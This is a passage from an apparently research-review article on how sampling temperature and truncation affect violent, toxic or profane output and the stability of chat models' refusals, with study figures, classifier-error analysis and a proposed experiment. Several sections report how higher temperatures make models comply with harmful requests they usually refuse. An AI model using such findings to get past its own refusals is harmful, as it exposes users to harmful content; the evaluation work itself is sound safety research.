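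The method preserves mistaken refusals as well as justified ones, so the share of harmless prompts the models answered was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower than under ordinary sampling. It doesn't help when the greedy reply is itself harmful. It can also miss refusals with unusual wording. It missed about a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, although sampling turned only about a fifth of the missed refusals into replies that weren't refusals.

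If a model agrees to write a story, the method doesn't change how the story is sampled, so it can't reduce the story's violence or swearing.

### Less stable decisions, but fewer harmful answers

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, found that chat models' compliance with harmful requests did not rise steadily with temperature. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model replied to every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with no top-k or top-p truncation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

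Decisions became less stable as the temperature rose. The table shows how often the five replies to a prompt at the same temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

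The average rose from 7.8% to 19.4%, but full compliance was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some replies at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help with the request. Howard and colleagues filtered out garbled text and Larsen did not, which plausibly explains at least part of the difference.

The two findings are compatible because a label can change in either direction, and the change can be minor, such as from a refusal to a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share of prompts whose 20 replies had inconsistent labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

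Some of the inconsistency comes from the judge or the computer running the model. Even at T = 0, small differences in the computer's arithmetic can change the text, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of the prompts. The judge sometimes gave different labels to identical replies, which accounts for at least 9 of that model's 81 inconsistent prompts at T = 0. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made this worse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut one judge's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but another's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

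Judge noise is unlikely to explain the whole rise with temperature, because Larsen used the same judge throughout. It could still contribute if high temperatures produce more borderline replies, which are harder to label consistently. Larsen also compared Claude's labels with a second judge's for the two models whose replies both had labelled. Counting only the replies on which the judges agreed reduced the share of inconsistent prompts from 26.8% to 17.5%.

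Much of the instability has little to do with intense content. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable kind, with 89.3% of them unstable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Larsen assigned the categories by keyword, so they are rough, but the results fit the idea that temperature matters most where the model's training gives no clear answer. Violent fiction could be such a case, because a model has to accept some violence in stories while refusing other requests that involve violence.

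### Mixed results elsewhere

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. They collected about 322,000 replies from nine chat models at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and three levels of numerical precision. Lowering the precision, known as quantization, makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Higher temperatures changed the average rate of harmful replies only modestly, but made decisions much less stable in the more vulnerable models. Instability reached 53.0% at T = 1.0 on their measure.

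Quantization alone usually did little damage. At the lowest precision, seven of the nine models produced harmful replies no more often than before quantization, and some produced them less often. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Combining quantization with high temperatures did not generally worsen the effects of either.

Training a model further for a particular purpose can affect its refusals more than temperature does. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on two sets of harmless instructions. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random starting conditions, and then gave the models 440 harmful requests. The extra training made all the models much more likely to comply, even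 though it contained no safety-related questions.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 slightly increased the Llama-based models' average compliance at every stage of training and had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. The increase for Llama was small compared with the differences between repeated training runs. In the most extreme case, compliance at T = 0.7 ranged from 73% to 82% across five versions of the same model. Researchers who had trained only one version could have concluded that raising the temperature reduced compliance.

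Fraser and colleagues also show why compliance and toxicity need separate measures. When asked for insults, a Llama-based model replied with a bland remark about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance although its toxicity score was only 0.040. A Mistral-based model answered the same request with actual insults and scored 0.899. A decoding setting could therefore reduce refusals without adding much abuse, or worsen the abuse without changing the number of refusals.

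The evidence for a harmful effect is stronger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied the decoding settings of two such models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found that both became less safe as temperature rose. For the smaller one, the share of prompts for which all five replies were safe fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature increased to 1.2. Changing p or k made little difference. This suggests that the harmful replies did not depend on very rare tokens, because a larger p or k would have let in more of them.

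However, requiring five safe replies out of five exaggerates the effect of randomness. Suppose each reply has an 80% chance of being safe. If all five replies to a prompt are identical, 80% of prompts pass. If the five are independent, only 33% pass, although the average reply is equally safe in both cases. A higher temperature makes replies more independent, so the share of prompts that pass can fall even when harmful replies are no more common.

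Long reasoning also gives sampling more chances to change the outcome before the answer begins. When Jiang and colleagues made models skip their reasoning, the answers were safer than those given after the normal long reasoning. Howard and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode in every model that had one, so their figures may not apply when it is on.

The 2023 study of ChatGPT found early signs of the same mixed pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 at temperatures from 0 to 1 on the ten prompts that had produced the most toxic replies and ten random ones. They found no clear relationship between temperature and toxicity, but highly toxic replies seemed more likely at high temperatures. With only 20 prompts, a few unusual replies could produce that impression.

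The same study shows how refusals affect average toxicity. On 20 requests for insults, GPT-4 always replied and had an average toxicity of 0.478, while the older GPT-3.5 replied 86% of the time and averaged 0.334. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to GPT-3.5's refusals. But if refusals score about zero, GPT-3.5 would have averaged about 0.41 had its insults been as toxic as GPT-4's. Refusals would then explain roughly half of the gap, and milder insults the rest.

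### How the same setting can push either way

The temperature formula shows why some models refuse less at high temperatures while others refuse more. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, as an answer or as a refusal, and the opening decides the rest. If an answer has probability c at T = 1, its probability at temperature T is

$$c_T = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}$$

Raising the temperature always moves the chance of refusal towards 50%, so the model answers more of the requests it usually refuses and refuses more of those it usually answers.

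| Chance of an answer at T = 1 | Greedy | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| 20% | 0% | 28% | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 57% | 55% |
| 90% | 100% | 81% | 75% |

The overall result depends on the mix of prompts. If a model has a 3% chance of answering each of 80 harmful prompts and a 90% chance of answering each of another 20, it will answer 20 under greedy decoding, an average of 20.4 at T = 1 and 27 at T = 2. With a 50/50 split, it will answer 50 under greedy decoding, an average of 46.5 at T = 1 and 45 at T = 2. A high temperature therefore makes the more cautious model less safe and the more permissive one slightly safer.

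Howard and colleagues found that sampling adds refusals as well as removing them. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts. In a typical round of sampling at T = 2.0, it lost about 75 of those refusals but refused about 40 of the 281 harmful prompts it hadn't refused before, which offset more than half of the loss. On one of the three tests, Gemma-4-E2B gained more refusals than it lost, which raised its refusal rate for harmful prompts from 83.5% to 85.1%.

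Incoherence can hide a loss of refusals, because a garbled reply neither refuses the request nor provides anything harmful. As the temperature rises, compliance may therefore increase while the replies still make sense, then fall once many of them don't. The turning point depends on the model and on truncation. Larsen used no truncation and saw the lowest compliance at T = 1.0, whereas most of the models tested by Howard and colleagues were still coherent at T = 2.0 because truncation limited sampling to their most probable tokens.

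## Where the explanations disagree, and what the measurements show

The four explanations disagree on three measurable points: whether the model assigns intense content a low probability, whether more random decoding produces more of it or only worse text that classifiers mislabel, and whether every way of raising diversity has the same effect.

### Is intense content improbable to the model?

The tail explanation holds only if a model gives intense content a lower probability than tame content. Word counts from human writing are only weak evidence of this, because a word's probability depends on its context. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) measured these probabilities for jokes.

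Dogra and colleagues took the set-ups of 10,000 jokes from Reddit and had six chat models from the OLMo 2, Llama and Mistral families write five punchlines for each. The set-ups contained no stereotypes, but the complete original jokes did, so the models could easily arrive at an offensive ending. A language-model judge then labelled each new joke non-toxic, mildly toxic or severely toxic. Because the models had been through safety training, the researchers expected toxic punchlines to be less probable, or the models to be less certain when writing them. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

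| Judge's label | Average entropy | Average surprisal | Surprisal minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 2.75 | 2.63 | −0.12 |
| Mildly toxic | 3.12 | 3.19 | +0.07 |
| Severely toxic | 2.94 | 2.81 | −0.13 |

Entropy was higher for both kinds of toxic joke than for harmless ones, as the researchers expected. Surprisal was highest for mildly toxic jokes, and only slightly higher for severely toxic jokes than for harmless ones. If surprisal was calculated with natural logarithms, a typical token had a probability of about 7% in a harmless punchline, 4% in a mildly toxic one and 6% in a severely toxic one.

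In the three OLMo models, average surprisal fell from 2.83 for jokes without a stereotype to 2.76 for strongly stereotyped ones, so the more offensive punchlines were slightly more predictable. In the other three models, it rose from 2.65 to 2.75.

The last column matters most for decoding, because a small rise in temperature makes text more likely when its surprisal is above its entropy. Based on these figures, a higher temperature should make mildly toxic jokes more common but should not make severely toxic jokes more likely relative to harmless ones. This is only a rough guide, since the figures are averages over six models and the rule is exact only near T = 1.

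Dogra and colleagues couldn't test that prediction because they generated every joke at T = 0.6. The fixed temperature also limits what the surprisal figures show. The models scored their own jokes, and a very improbable punchline would hardly ever appear at that temperature, so the sample leaves out most of the low-probability tail. The researchers also seem to have scored each set-up and punchline without the instruction to be funny, which could make any joke look less likely than it was when the model wrote it.

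Even so, the judge rated about a third of the jokes toxic at a fairly low temperature, so in this setting, at least, toxicity was part of the models' ordinary output. Telling the models not to be offensive reduced the toxic share only slightly, from 48.2% to 46.3% for one OLMo model and from 27.1% to 26.1% for one Mistral model.

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on the other side. It measured perplexity, the number of equally likely choices that would give the same average surprisal. For the base model Falcon-7B, perplexity was 171 on toxic comments by Wikipedia editors and 9 on Wikipedia text. But the two kinds of text differ in much more than toxicity. Angry comments are full of misspellings and slang, and the model has probably seen many encyclopedia articles. Harmless comments from the same discussions would be a fairer comparison.

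*Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (2026) also links upsetting wording to higher perplexity, this time in stories for young readers, where such wording should be unexpected. The joke results come from a genre where such wording is common, so the two findings are compatible. Together they are evidence against assuming that intense content is improbable in every genre.

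A direct test would be fairly easy for fiction. Researchers could take human-written stories, label the violent and profane sentences, and compare their surprisal and entropy with those of tame sentences in the same stories. Using human text would also avoid the problem that a model's own samples leave out low-probability text.

### Is the increase real, or just worse text?

A high temperature makes text less coherent as well as more varied, so some of the apparent increase in intense content could be nonsense that readers or classifiers mistake for hostility.

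The most complete early evidence comes from Dhamala and colleagues, who tested the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-Neo 1.3B, two base models that are now very old. Their prompts either mentioned groups of people, as in "The man worked as", or were the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. They tried nine values of p from 0.1 to 0.9, ten values of k from 10 to 2,000 and six temperatures from 0.4 to 0.9. At each setting, they generated 100 continuations per prompt and kept one sentence from each.

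They then counted sentences with negative sentiment, using a tool based mainly on the emotional ratings of individual words. They also counted sentences with negative regard, which portray the group badly. Both counts rose with the variety of three-word sequences in the text. The correlations were above 0.83 for the template prompts and above 0.90 for the Wikipedia ones, whichever decoding method the researchers varied.

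The increase was largest for groups that started with the least negative text. As temperature rose, the share of GPT-2's sentences with negative regard went from 15.6% to 28.1% for sentences about women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for those about men. As p rose, GPT-Neo's share went from 14.2% to 34.9% for sentences about Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for those about atheists. This fits the idea that text that starts out mild has more room to get worse.

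To see whether the words had changed, Dhamala and colleagues counted matches with a list of 4,783 negative words. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of these words from 0.34% to 1.67% in text about Christians, and from 2.26% to 2.63% in text about atheists. This count doesn't use a classifier, so the models did use more negative words.

However, the lowest settings are a poor baseline because at p = 0.1 a model makes almost the same choices every time. The 100 continuations of a prompt may contain very few distinct sentences, so one phrase can decide the result for the whole prompt. In the printed examples, "the woman worked as a" led to a social worker at p = 0.8 and to a "prostitute for a year before she was arrested" at p = 0.2.

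The tests also covered only temperatures below 1, although people usually set T to 1 or higher for extra variety. Negative sentences increased while p was still below 0.9, whereas *Leashing the Inner Demons* found that GPT-2's toxicity on story prompts rose only above about 0.9. The models and prompts were not identical, but the comparison suggests that negative sentiment can increase even when sampling excludes the last tenth of the probability, where the toxic words supposedly are.

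#### Does poor quality explain it?

Dhamala and colleagues also had crowd workers rate the quality of 150 GPT-2 sentences at each setting, from very poor to excellent. Although their coefficients suggest that quality and negativity were correlated, they concluded that the two were not.

| What varied | Correlations between quality and negativity |
|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.88, −0.86, −0.84, −0.28* |
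| Top-p | −0.73, −0.60, −0.50*, −0.33* |
| Top-k | −0.65, −0.63, 0.23*, 0.27* |

An asterisk marks a coefficient reported as not statistically significant. Ten of the twelve coefficients are negative, which means that worse text tended to be more negative. With so few settings, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude for the six temperatures, or 0.63 for the ten values of k, to pass the usual 5% threshold. Three of the four temperature coefficients pass. The nonsignificant coefficients are weak evidence that no relationship exists, because a moderate one would often have gone undetected.

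The coefficients don't show that poor quality causes negativity. Raising the temperature could independently make text worse and more negative, which would also produce a correlation between the two. Comparing good and bad sentences generated at the same temperature would help to distinguish these explanations.

The researchers checked whether their tools overreact to broken sentences by randomly swapping words in 1,489 well-rated sentences. Swapping half the words lowered the share with negative regard from 23.89% to 21.72%, and the share with negative sentiment from 15.84% to 15.43%. If the tools overreacted to broken sentences, both shares should have risen.

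This is reassuring mainly about word order. The sentiment tool works largely word by word, so reordering a sentence was unlikely to change its score much. A high temperature also introduces different words, such as a stray insult in the middle of nonsense, which reordering can't imitate.

In a second check, people labelled 164 poor sentences. The rank correlation between their labels and the automatic ones was 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment. The tools evidently agree with human judgments of poor text to some extent, but a correlation can't show whether they flag too much of it.

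### How far can the classifiers be trusted?

Dogra and colleagues measured the toxicity of their jokes with a trained classifier and a language-model judge, and the results are hard to reconcile. On average, the classifier labelled 70.9% of the jokes toxic, while the judge labelled 34.6% toxic. The two methods also ranked the six models differently. Mistral Small had the highest toxicity according to the classifier (73.9%) but the lowest according to the judge (28.5%). The 13-billion-parameter OLMo model had the lowest according to the classifier (69.4%) and the highest according to the judge (44.2%).

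When the researchers told the models to imitate famous comedians, average toxicity rose by about five percentage points on both the classifier and the judge. Two tools can therefore measure different amounts of toxic text and still both show an increase. Their results for individual models matched poorly, however. For Llama, the classifier showed a rise of 5.8 points and the judge a rise of 0.6.

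The classifier's training data may explain part of the gap. The data came from *ToxiGen* (2022), a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and many of the jokes were about such groups. Classifiers can mistake the mention of a group for an attack on it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the passages that Perspective API flagged, but in only 0.7% of all passages. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check on the flags and judged 34% toxic, 32% false alarms and the rest unclear.

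The judge isn't obviously better. In a separate test on satire, Dogra and colleagues' Llama judge labelled about 82% of the original, serious news headlines toxic. News is often grim, and the judge was probably responding to unpleasant subjects as much as to offensive language.

Changing the toxicity classifier can reverse a conclusion. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 continue Wikipedia openings about women and men. At temperature 1.0, one classifier scored the text about women 1.83 times as high as the text about men, while Perspective API scored it 0.85 times as high. In GPT-2's text, the ratio also changed with length, from 1.07 after 10 tokens to 1.43 after 50, so a decoding experiment should compare texts of the same length.

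Errors that increase as the text deteriorates are the worst kind for decoding experiments. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, compared a GPT-5-mini judge with human labels on 900 texts from nine models. The judge agreed with the human labels on 87.6% of all the texts, but on only 64% of those from OPT, an older base model. Most of the OPT errors were harmless texts that the judge labelled hateful. The judge made no errors on texts from two recent OpenAI models, but these were easy to label because the models had mostly declined to answer.

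Becker and colleagues mention that the smaller models sometimes wrote nonsense, and that profanity could be mistaken for hate. They didn't test whether incoherence caused the errors. If it did, raising the temperature could increase the measured share of intense stories without changing the actual share. Suppose 10% of stories are intense at every temperature, and a judge catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 3% of the other stories when they are coherent and 15% when they are garbled, the measured share nearly doubles, from 11.7% to 22.5%.

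Adding more judges only partly solves the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), three older models caught about 60% of toxic texts on average and wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless ones. All three missed 14.2% of the toxic texts, compared with at most 6% if their errors had been independent. All three also flagged 4.3% of the harmless texts, compared with about 0.3% if their errors had been independent.

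*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models and people disagree mostly about texts on which people also disagree with each other, so some disagreement is unavoidable. A cruder kind of mistake appeared in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), where a toxicity model's scores for simple children's stories often depended on particular words and sometimes did not reflect the meaning of the sentence.

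The increase in negative words is well supported for old base models at low decoding settings. Whether more random decoding makes stories more violent is much less clear, because none of the tools used here measured violence in fiction, and their errors may depend on the decoding setting.

### Do all ways of raising diversity have the same effect?

The few comparisons suggest that the choice of decoding method affects how much intense content appears. It shouldn't matter much if such content appears simply because unlikely words become more likely. Dhamala and colleagues found that, for GPT-2 with template prompts, top-k produced fewer negative sentences than top-p or temperature at the same level of diversity. They didn't recommend one method over the others, because with enough tuning all three could reach about the same combination of diversity, quality and negativity.

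*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that harmful answers from chat models increased more with temperature than with top-p or top-k. Thennal D K and Hatzel varied both temperature and top-p, the latter from 0.85 to 1.0, and found that top-p had no consistent effect on how similar a model's stories were. If top-p doesn't change the stories much, it is unlikely to change how violent they are.

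Other work compares decoding methods only on quality. In *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (2019), people found chatbot replies sampled at a temperature of 1.0 less fluent, coherent and interesting than those sampled at 0.5. Sampling from the ten most probable words gave a better balance of quality and variety than adjusting the temperature.

None of these comparisons includes the anti-language-model objective or counts violence, profanity and sexual content separately in stories. The most useful comparison for explaining the 2020 observation would test that objective against an ordinary temperature change in the same model, with the same prompts and the same amount of randomness.

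A fair comparison with temperature requires equal randomness, because the objective flattens the distribution as well as favouring words tied to the prompt. In the earlier example of the assassin reaching into his coat, "knife" and "grenade" together have a 10% chance. The objective, at λ = 0.35 and without truncation, raises this to 36%. The temperature built into the formula, 1.54, would raise it only to 19%, but that distribution has lower entropy than the objective's. A temperature of about 2.4 gives the same entropy as the objective and raises the chance to 27%. The remaining nine percentage points come from the extra weight the objective gives to words that suit an assassin.

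### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the amount of intense content should change as decoding becomes more random. A tame prompt usually gets a harmless continuation under ordinary decoding, while a dark prompt often gets an intense one. The last row covers the possibility that only the quality of the text changes.

| Explanation | Base and chat models | Tame prompts | Dark prompts | Objective compared with temperature at equal entropy |
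|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense wording is improbable | Larger increase in base models | Increase | Little change or a decrease | About the same |
| The objective favours wording tied to the prompt | Both, but only with the objective | Little or no extra increase | Increase | More after dark prompts, slightly less after tame ones |
| Training text and opening words set the tone | Depends on training text; smaller effect in chat models | Increase if the training text was dark | Decrease | About the same if both change the opening equally |
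| Sampling weakens refusals | Chat models only | No change | Increase where the model usually refuses | Probably less |
| Classifiers misread poor text | Any model whose text deteriorates | Higher scores but no change in careful human counts | The same | Higher scores for whichever gives worse text |

Dark prompts best distinguish the first two explanations. The first and third make similar predictions in most of the table, but only the third predicts additional intense content after decoding returns to normal.

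The prediction about refusals in the last column follows from the formula. A refusal is much more likely after a harmful request than without any request, so the objective should favour it. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 97% of the time, and opens with a refusal 5% of the time when there is no request. Setting λ to 0.35 raises the chance of a refusal to about 99%, while a temperature of 1.54 lowers it to about 90%. This calculation treats the refusal as a single choice, and nobody appears to have tested the prediction. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, harmless answers turned harmful at a low rate, which fits what the fourth explanation predicts for tame prompts, though they weren't testing stories.

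### An experiment that would separate them

The GPT-2 Medium models from the 2020 experiment are still available, so they are the natural place to start. Readers would first sort the prompts into tame and dark ones, before seeing any stories. Each prompt would then get stories under four settings:

1. Ordinary sampling at T = 1 throughout.
2. The anti-language-model objective for the first 20 tokens, then ordinary sampling.
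3. A higher temperature for the first 20 tokens, with the same entropy as the objective, then ordinary sampling.
4. Ordinary sampling for the first 20 tokens, then a higher temperature.

A suitable strength for the objective is λ = 0.2, where DeLucia and colleagues saw more intense content but not yet noticeably worse grammar. In the third setting, the program would calculate at each step the entropy of the distribution the objective would produce, then search for the temperature that gives the same entropy. Entropy rises steadily with temperature, so only one temperature fits. The fourth setting could use the average of those temperatures.

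All four settings should apply truncation, which limits the permitted tokens, before changing the probabilities, so that the same tokens are available at any given point in a story. Repeating the experiment with truncation last would test the role of low-probability tokens.

Equal entropy at each step doesn't guarantee equally surprising stories, so comparing the perplexity of the finished text is also worthwhile. *Mirostat* (2020) describes a decoding method that controls perplexity directly, which would be another way to match the settings.

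#### Counting the content

Readers should label the stories without knowing which decoding setting produced them. They should answer separate yes-or-no questions about violence, sexual content, profanity and dark humour, since the explanations may be right about some of these and wrong about others. Asking readers to choose a single category would work badly. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, human raters agreed moderately on whether a message was toxic (a kappa of 0.55) but much less on the kind of toxicity (0.32).

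Comparing two stories may be easier than grading one. When people made some of Thennal D K and Hatzel's story comparisons, pairs of readers agreed 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Researchers could show readers two stories written from the same prompt and ask which is more violent.

The opening and the rest of the story should have separate labels. If the second and third settings produce more intense content after token 20, the opening must have caused it, because decoding was back to normal by then.

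#### Controlling for coherence

A different group of readers should rate coherence, so that a gory scene doesn't influence the rating. The researchers can then see whether the difference between settings remains among equally coherent stories. They should also report the results for all stories, because leaving out the incoherent ones could remove some of the effect.

Including some deliberately damaged stories would help. The researchers could replace random words in stories from the first setting with harmless ones until the stories are about as incoherent as those from the other settings. If readers or classifiers find more violence in the damaged versions than in the originals, they are reacting to the damage.

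#### How many stories?

If a setting raises the share of intense stories from 10% to 15%, about 700 stories per setting would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Testing whether the setting's effect differs between tame and dark prompts takes more stories. If the share rises from 10% to 15% after tame prompts but stays at 40% after dark ones, the experiment needs about 2,200 stories for each combination of setting and prompt type, or 17,600 in all.

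With two readers per story and a minute per reading, that is almost 600 hours of work. A language-model judge could label most of the stories instead, provided that people also label a sample from every combination. The sample shows how often the judge catches intense stories (s) and how often it wrongly flags others (f), and these rates give a corrected share:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} - f}{s - f}$$

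In the earlier example, this turns both 11.7% and 22.5% back into 10%. It works only if s and f come from the same setting as the stories, since the judge may make more mistakes on worse text. The rates are also estimates, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops statistical tests for comparisons that rely on an imperfect judge. Labelling 200 stories per combination by hand would take about 53 hours of reading.

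A second round should compare a recent chat model with its base version, counting refusals separately. It could need many more samples if intense content is rare. In the study of children's stories, at most five of the 1,290 stories in each set contained upsetting material, or about 0.4%. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 5,800 stories per decoding setting.

Ordinary sampling becomes impractical for even rarer content, because finding one example of a one-in-a-million event takes about a million stories. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a copy of the model so that it produces the event more often, then weight each sample by how likely the original model was to write it. In the tests that were easiest to check, their method needed over 800 times less computation on average than ordinary sampling for events rarer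 than one in ten million. Running it at two temperatures would show whether very rare content becomes more common, even if a sample of ordinary size would contain no examples at either setting.

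## Choosing and testing decoding settings in a product

Developers have to choose decoding settings before researchers have settled why those settings affect violent, sexual or profane content. The companies that run many recent models no longer let developers set temperature, top-p or top-k.

### Who controls the settings now

OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to leave temperature and top-p out of their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't change the temperature of those two models. A developer who turns off reasoning in order to change the temperature has changed both, and either could affect how violent the model's stories are.

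Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in its Gemini API on July 21, 2026. Two models released that day ignore the settings but still accept requests that contain them, according to a blog post by Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer. In October, Google began sending requests for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash automatically. If an application relied on a low temperature, that setting could have stopped working then without any change to the application's code.

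Anthropic has also restricted these settings. When it launched Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it asked developers to set either temperature or top-p but not both, according to its *Release Notes*. AWS's *Request and Response* lists the same restriction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 supports none of the three settings, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter ignores these settings if a developer sends them to Opus 4.7.

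For models that still accept a temperature, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* recommends starting at 1.0 and raising it if the responses are too generic. Developers can check whether a setting has any effect by generating 20 replies to one prompt at its lowest value and 20 at its highest. If both sets are equally varied, the model is probably ignoring the setting.

Without these settings, a developer can still get more varied stories by changing the prompt, for example by choosing a location or main character at random. This needs testing too, since the opening words strongly affect how dark a story becomes.

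#### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose all the decoding settings, but many people keep the defaults, which differ between models and programs. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists several. The settings file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives a temperature of 0.6, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, uses 0.8. Mistral suggests 0.15 for its chat models. In the earlier example of the stranger reaching into his coat, the chance of a knife or grenade without truncation would be 2.8% at a temperature of 0.6 and 6.3% at 0.8.

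Two developers could also report identical settings and get different stories because their software applies the settings in a different order. The usual order is temperature and then truncation, but llama.cpp truncates first by default. With a temperature of 1.5 and top-p at 0.9, the stranger takes out a knife 14% of the time in the usual order and never in llama.cpp's.

### Keeping text readable at high temperatures

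Developers who want more variety often raise the temperature and rely on truncation to keep the text coherent. La Rosa tested how well this works on thirteen open-weight models, using 50 school maths problems and 50 harder multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10.

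The six fragile models mostly failed by writing until they reached the length limit or never stating an answer, and their share of wrong answers didn't rise. Truncation largely fixed these failures. At a temperature of 1.3, the best truncation rule brought each fragile model to within six points of its accuracy at 0.7. On the robust models, no rule improved accuracy at 0.7 or 1.0.

Fragility is hard to guess from a model's name. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, yet Hermes lost 19 points and Llama lost 38. A developer who adapts a model should therefore repeat the temperature test on the adapted version.

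The case for min-p, a truncation rule meant for high temperatures, is weaker than its popularity suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence from the paper that introduced min-p and found that the original analysis had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling without truncation. They then compared min-p with other methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one of the twelve comparisons favoured min-p.

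The inventors of min-p ran a second human study in response. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p beat other methods in that study mainly at high temperatures, where scores were lower overall. With the high-diversity settings, people rated min-p's stories lower for both quality and diversity at a temperature of 2 than at 1, so a developer who raised the temperature that far would have taken on extra risk without getting better or more varied stories.

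*Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for much higher temperatures. Min-k sorts the tokens by the model's raw scores, finds the steepest drop between neighbours, giving more weight to drops near the top, and discards everything below it. Raising the temperature shrinks all the gaps in proportion, so the cutoff stays in the same place. At a temperature of 10, models using min-k still solved some maths problems, while those using top-k, top-p or min-p solved almost none.

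### Why readable text needs more checking

When a high temperature produces gibberish, developers notice and lower the temperature. A truncation rule that keeps the text readable removes that warning, but temperature still changes the odds among the remaining words. Suppose that in the example of the stranger, min-k's cutoff falls just below "grenade", so all four words remain. The chance of a knife or grenade rises from 10% at a temperature of 1 to 44% at 10, and every version of the sentence still makes sense.

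Truncation could also reduce intense content, if most of it comes from the improbable words that the rule discards. We can't tell from the research on these rules which effect is larger, because none of the evaluations counted violence, sexual content or profanity. La Rosa measured accuracy. Ding and colleagues measured accuracy, an AI judge's preferences on 500 creative-writing prompts and people's preferences on 200 pairs of texts. The min-p studies measured accuracy, quality and diversity.

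For most products, the model's recommended temperature is a sensible starting point, or about 0.7 to 1.0 if there isn't one. Developers should go higher only if readers can tell that the stories are more varied and a content check shows no unacceptable increase in violent, sexual or profane content.

### Adding variety from a base model

Another approach is to restore some of the variety that chat training removes. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of five models on 53 premises from WritingPrompts, generating 50 stories per premise. The chat versions were less varied on every measure. In the OLMo models, whose intermediate versions are public, most of the loss of variety came from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

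Their remedy, conformative decoding, uses the base model to guide the chat model as it writes. It usually made the stories more varied without reducing their quality.

The base model may bring back intense content along with the variety. Suppose the chat model gives a swear word a probability of 0.1% and the base model gives it 2%. A simple average is 1.05%, about ten times the chat model's figure. Giving the base model less weight can limit this, but the base model might also weaken refusals, since nobody trained it to refuse.

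Peeperkorn and colleagues measured diversity and quality, not intense content, and they removed inappropriate or offensive prompts by hand before starting. The method's effect on violence and profanity therefore seems untested, especially for dark premises. Developers who try it should generate stories from the same premises, including some dark ones, with and without the base model's guidance.

### Reducing intense content without losing variety

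It is possible to make text less toxic and more varied at the same time, at least by automatic measures. The researchers behind *Leashing the Inner Demons* did this with a second model that they had deliberately made toxic:

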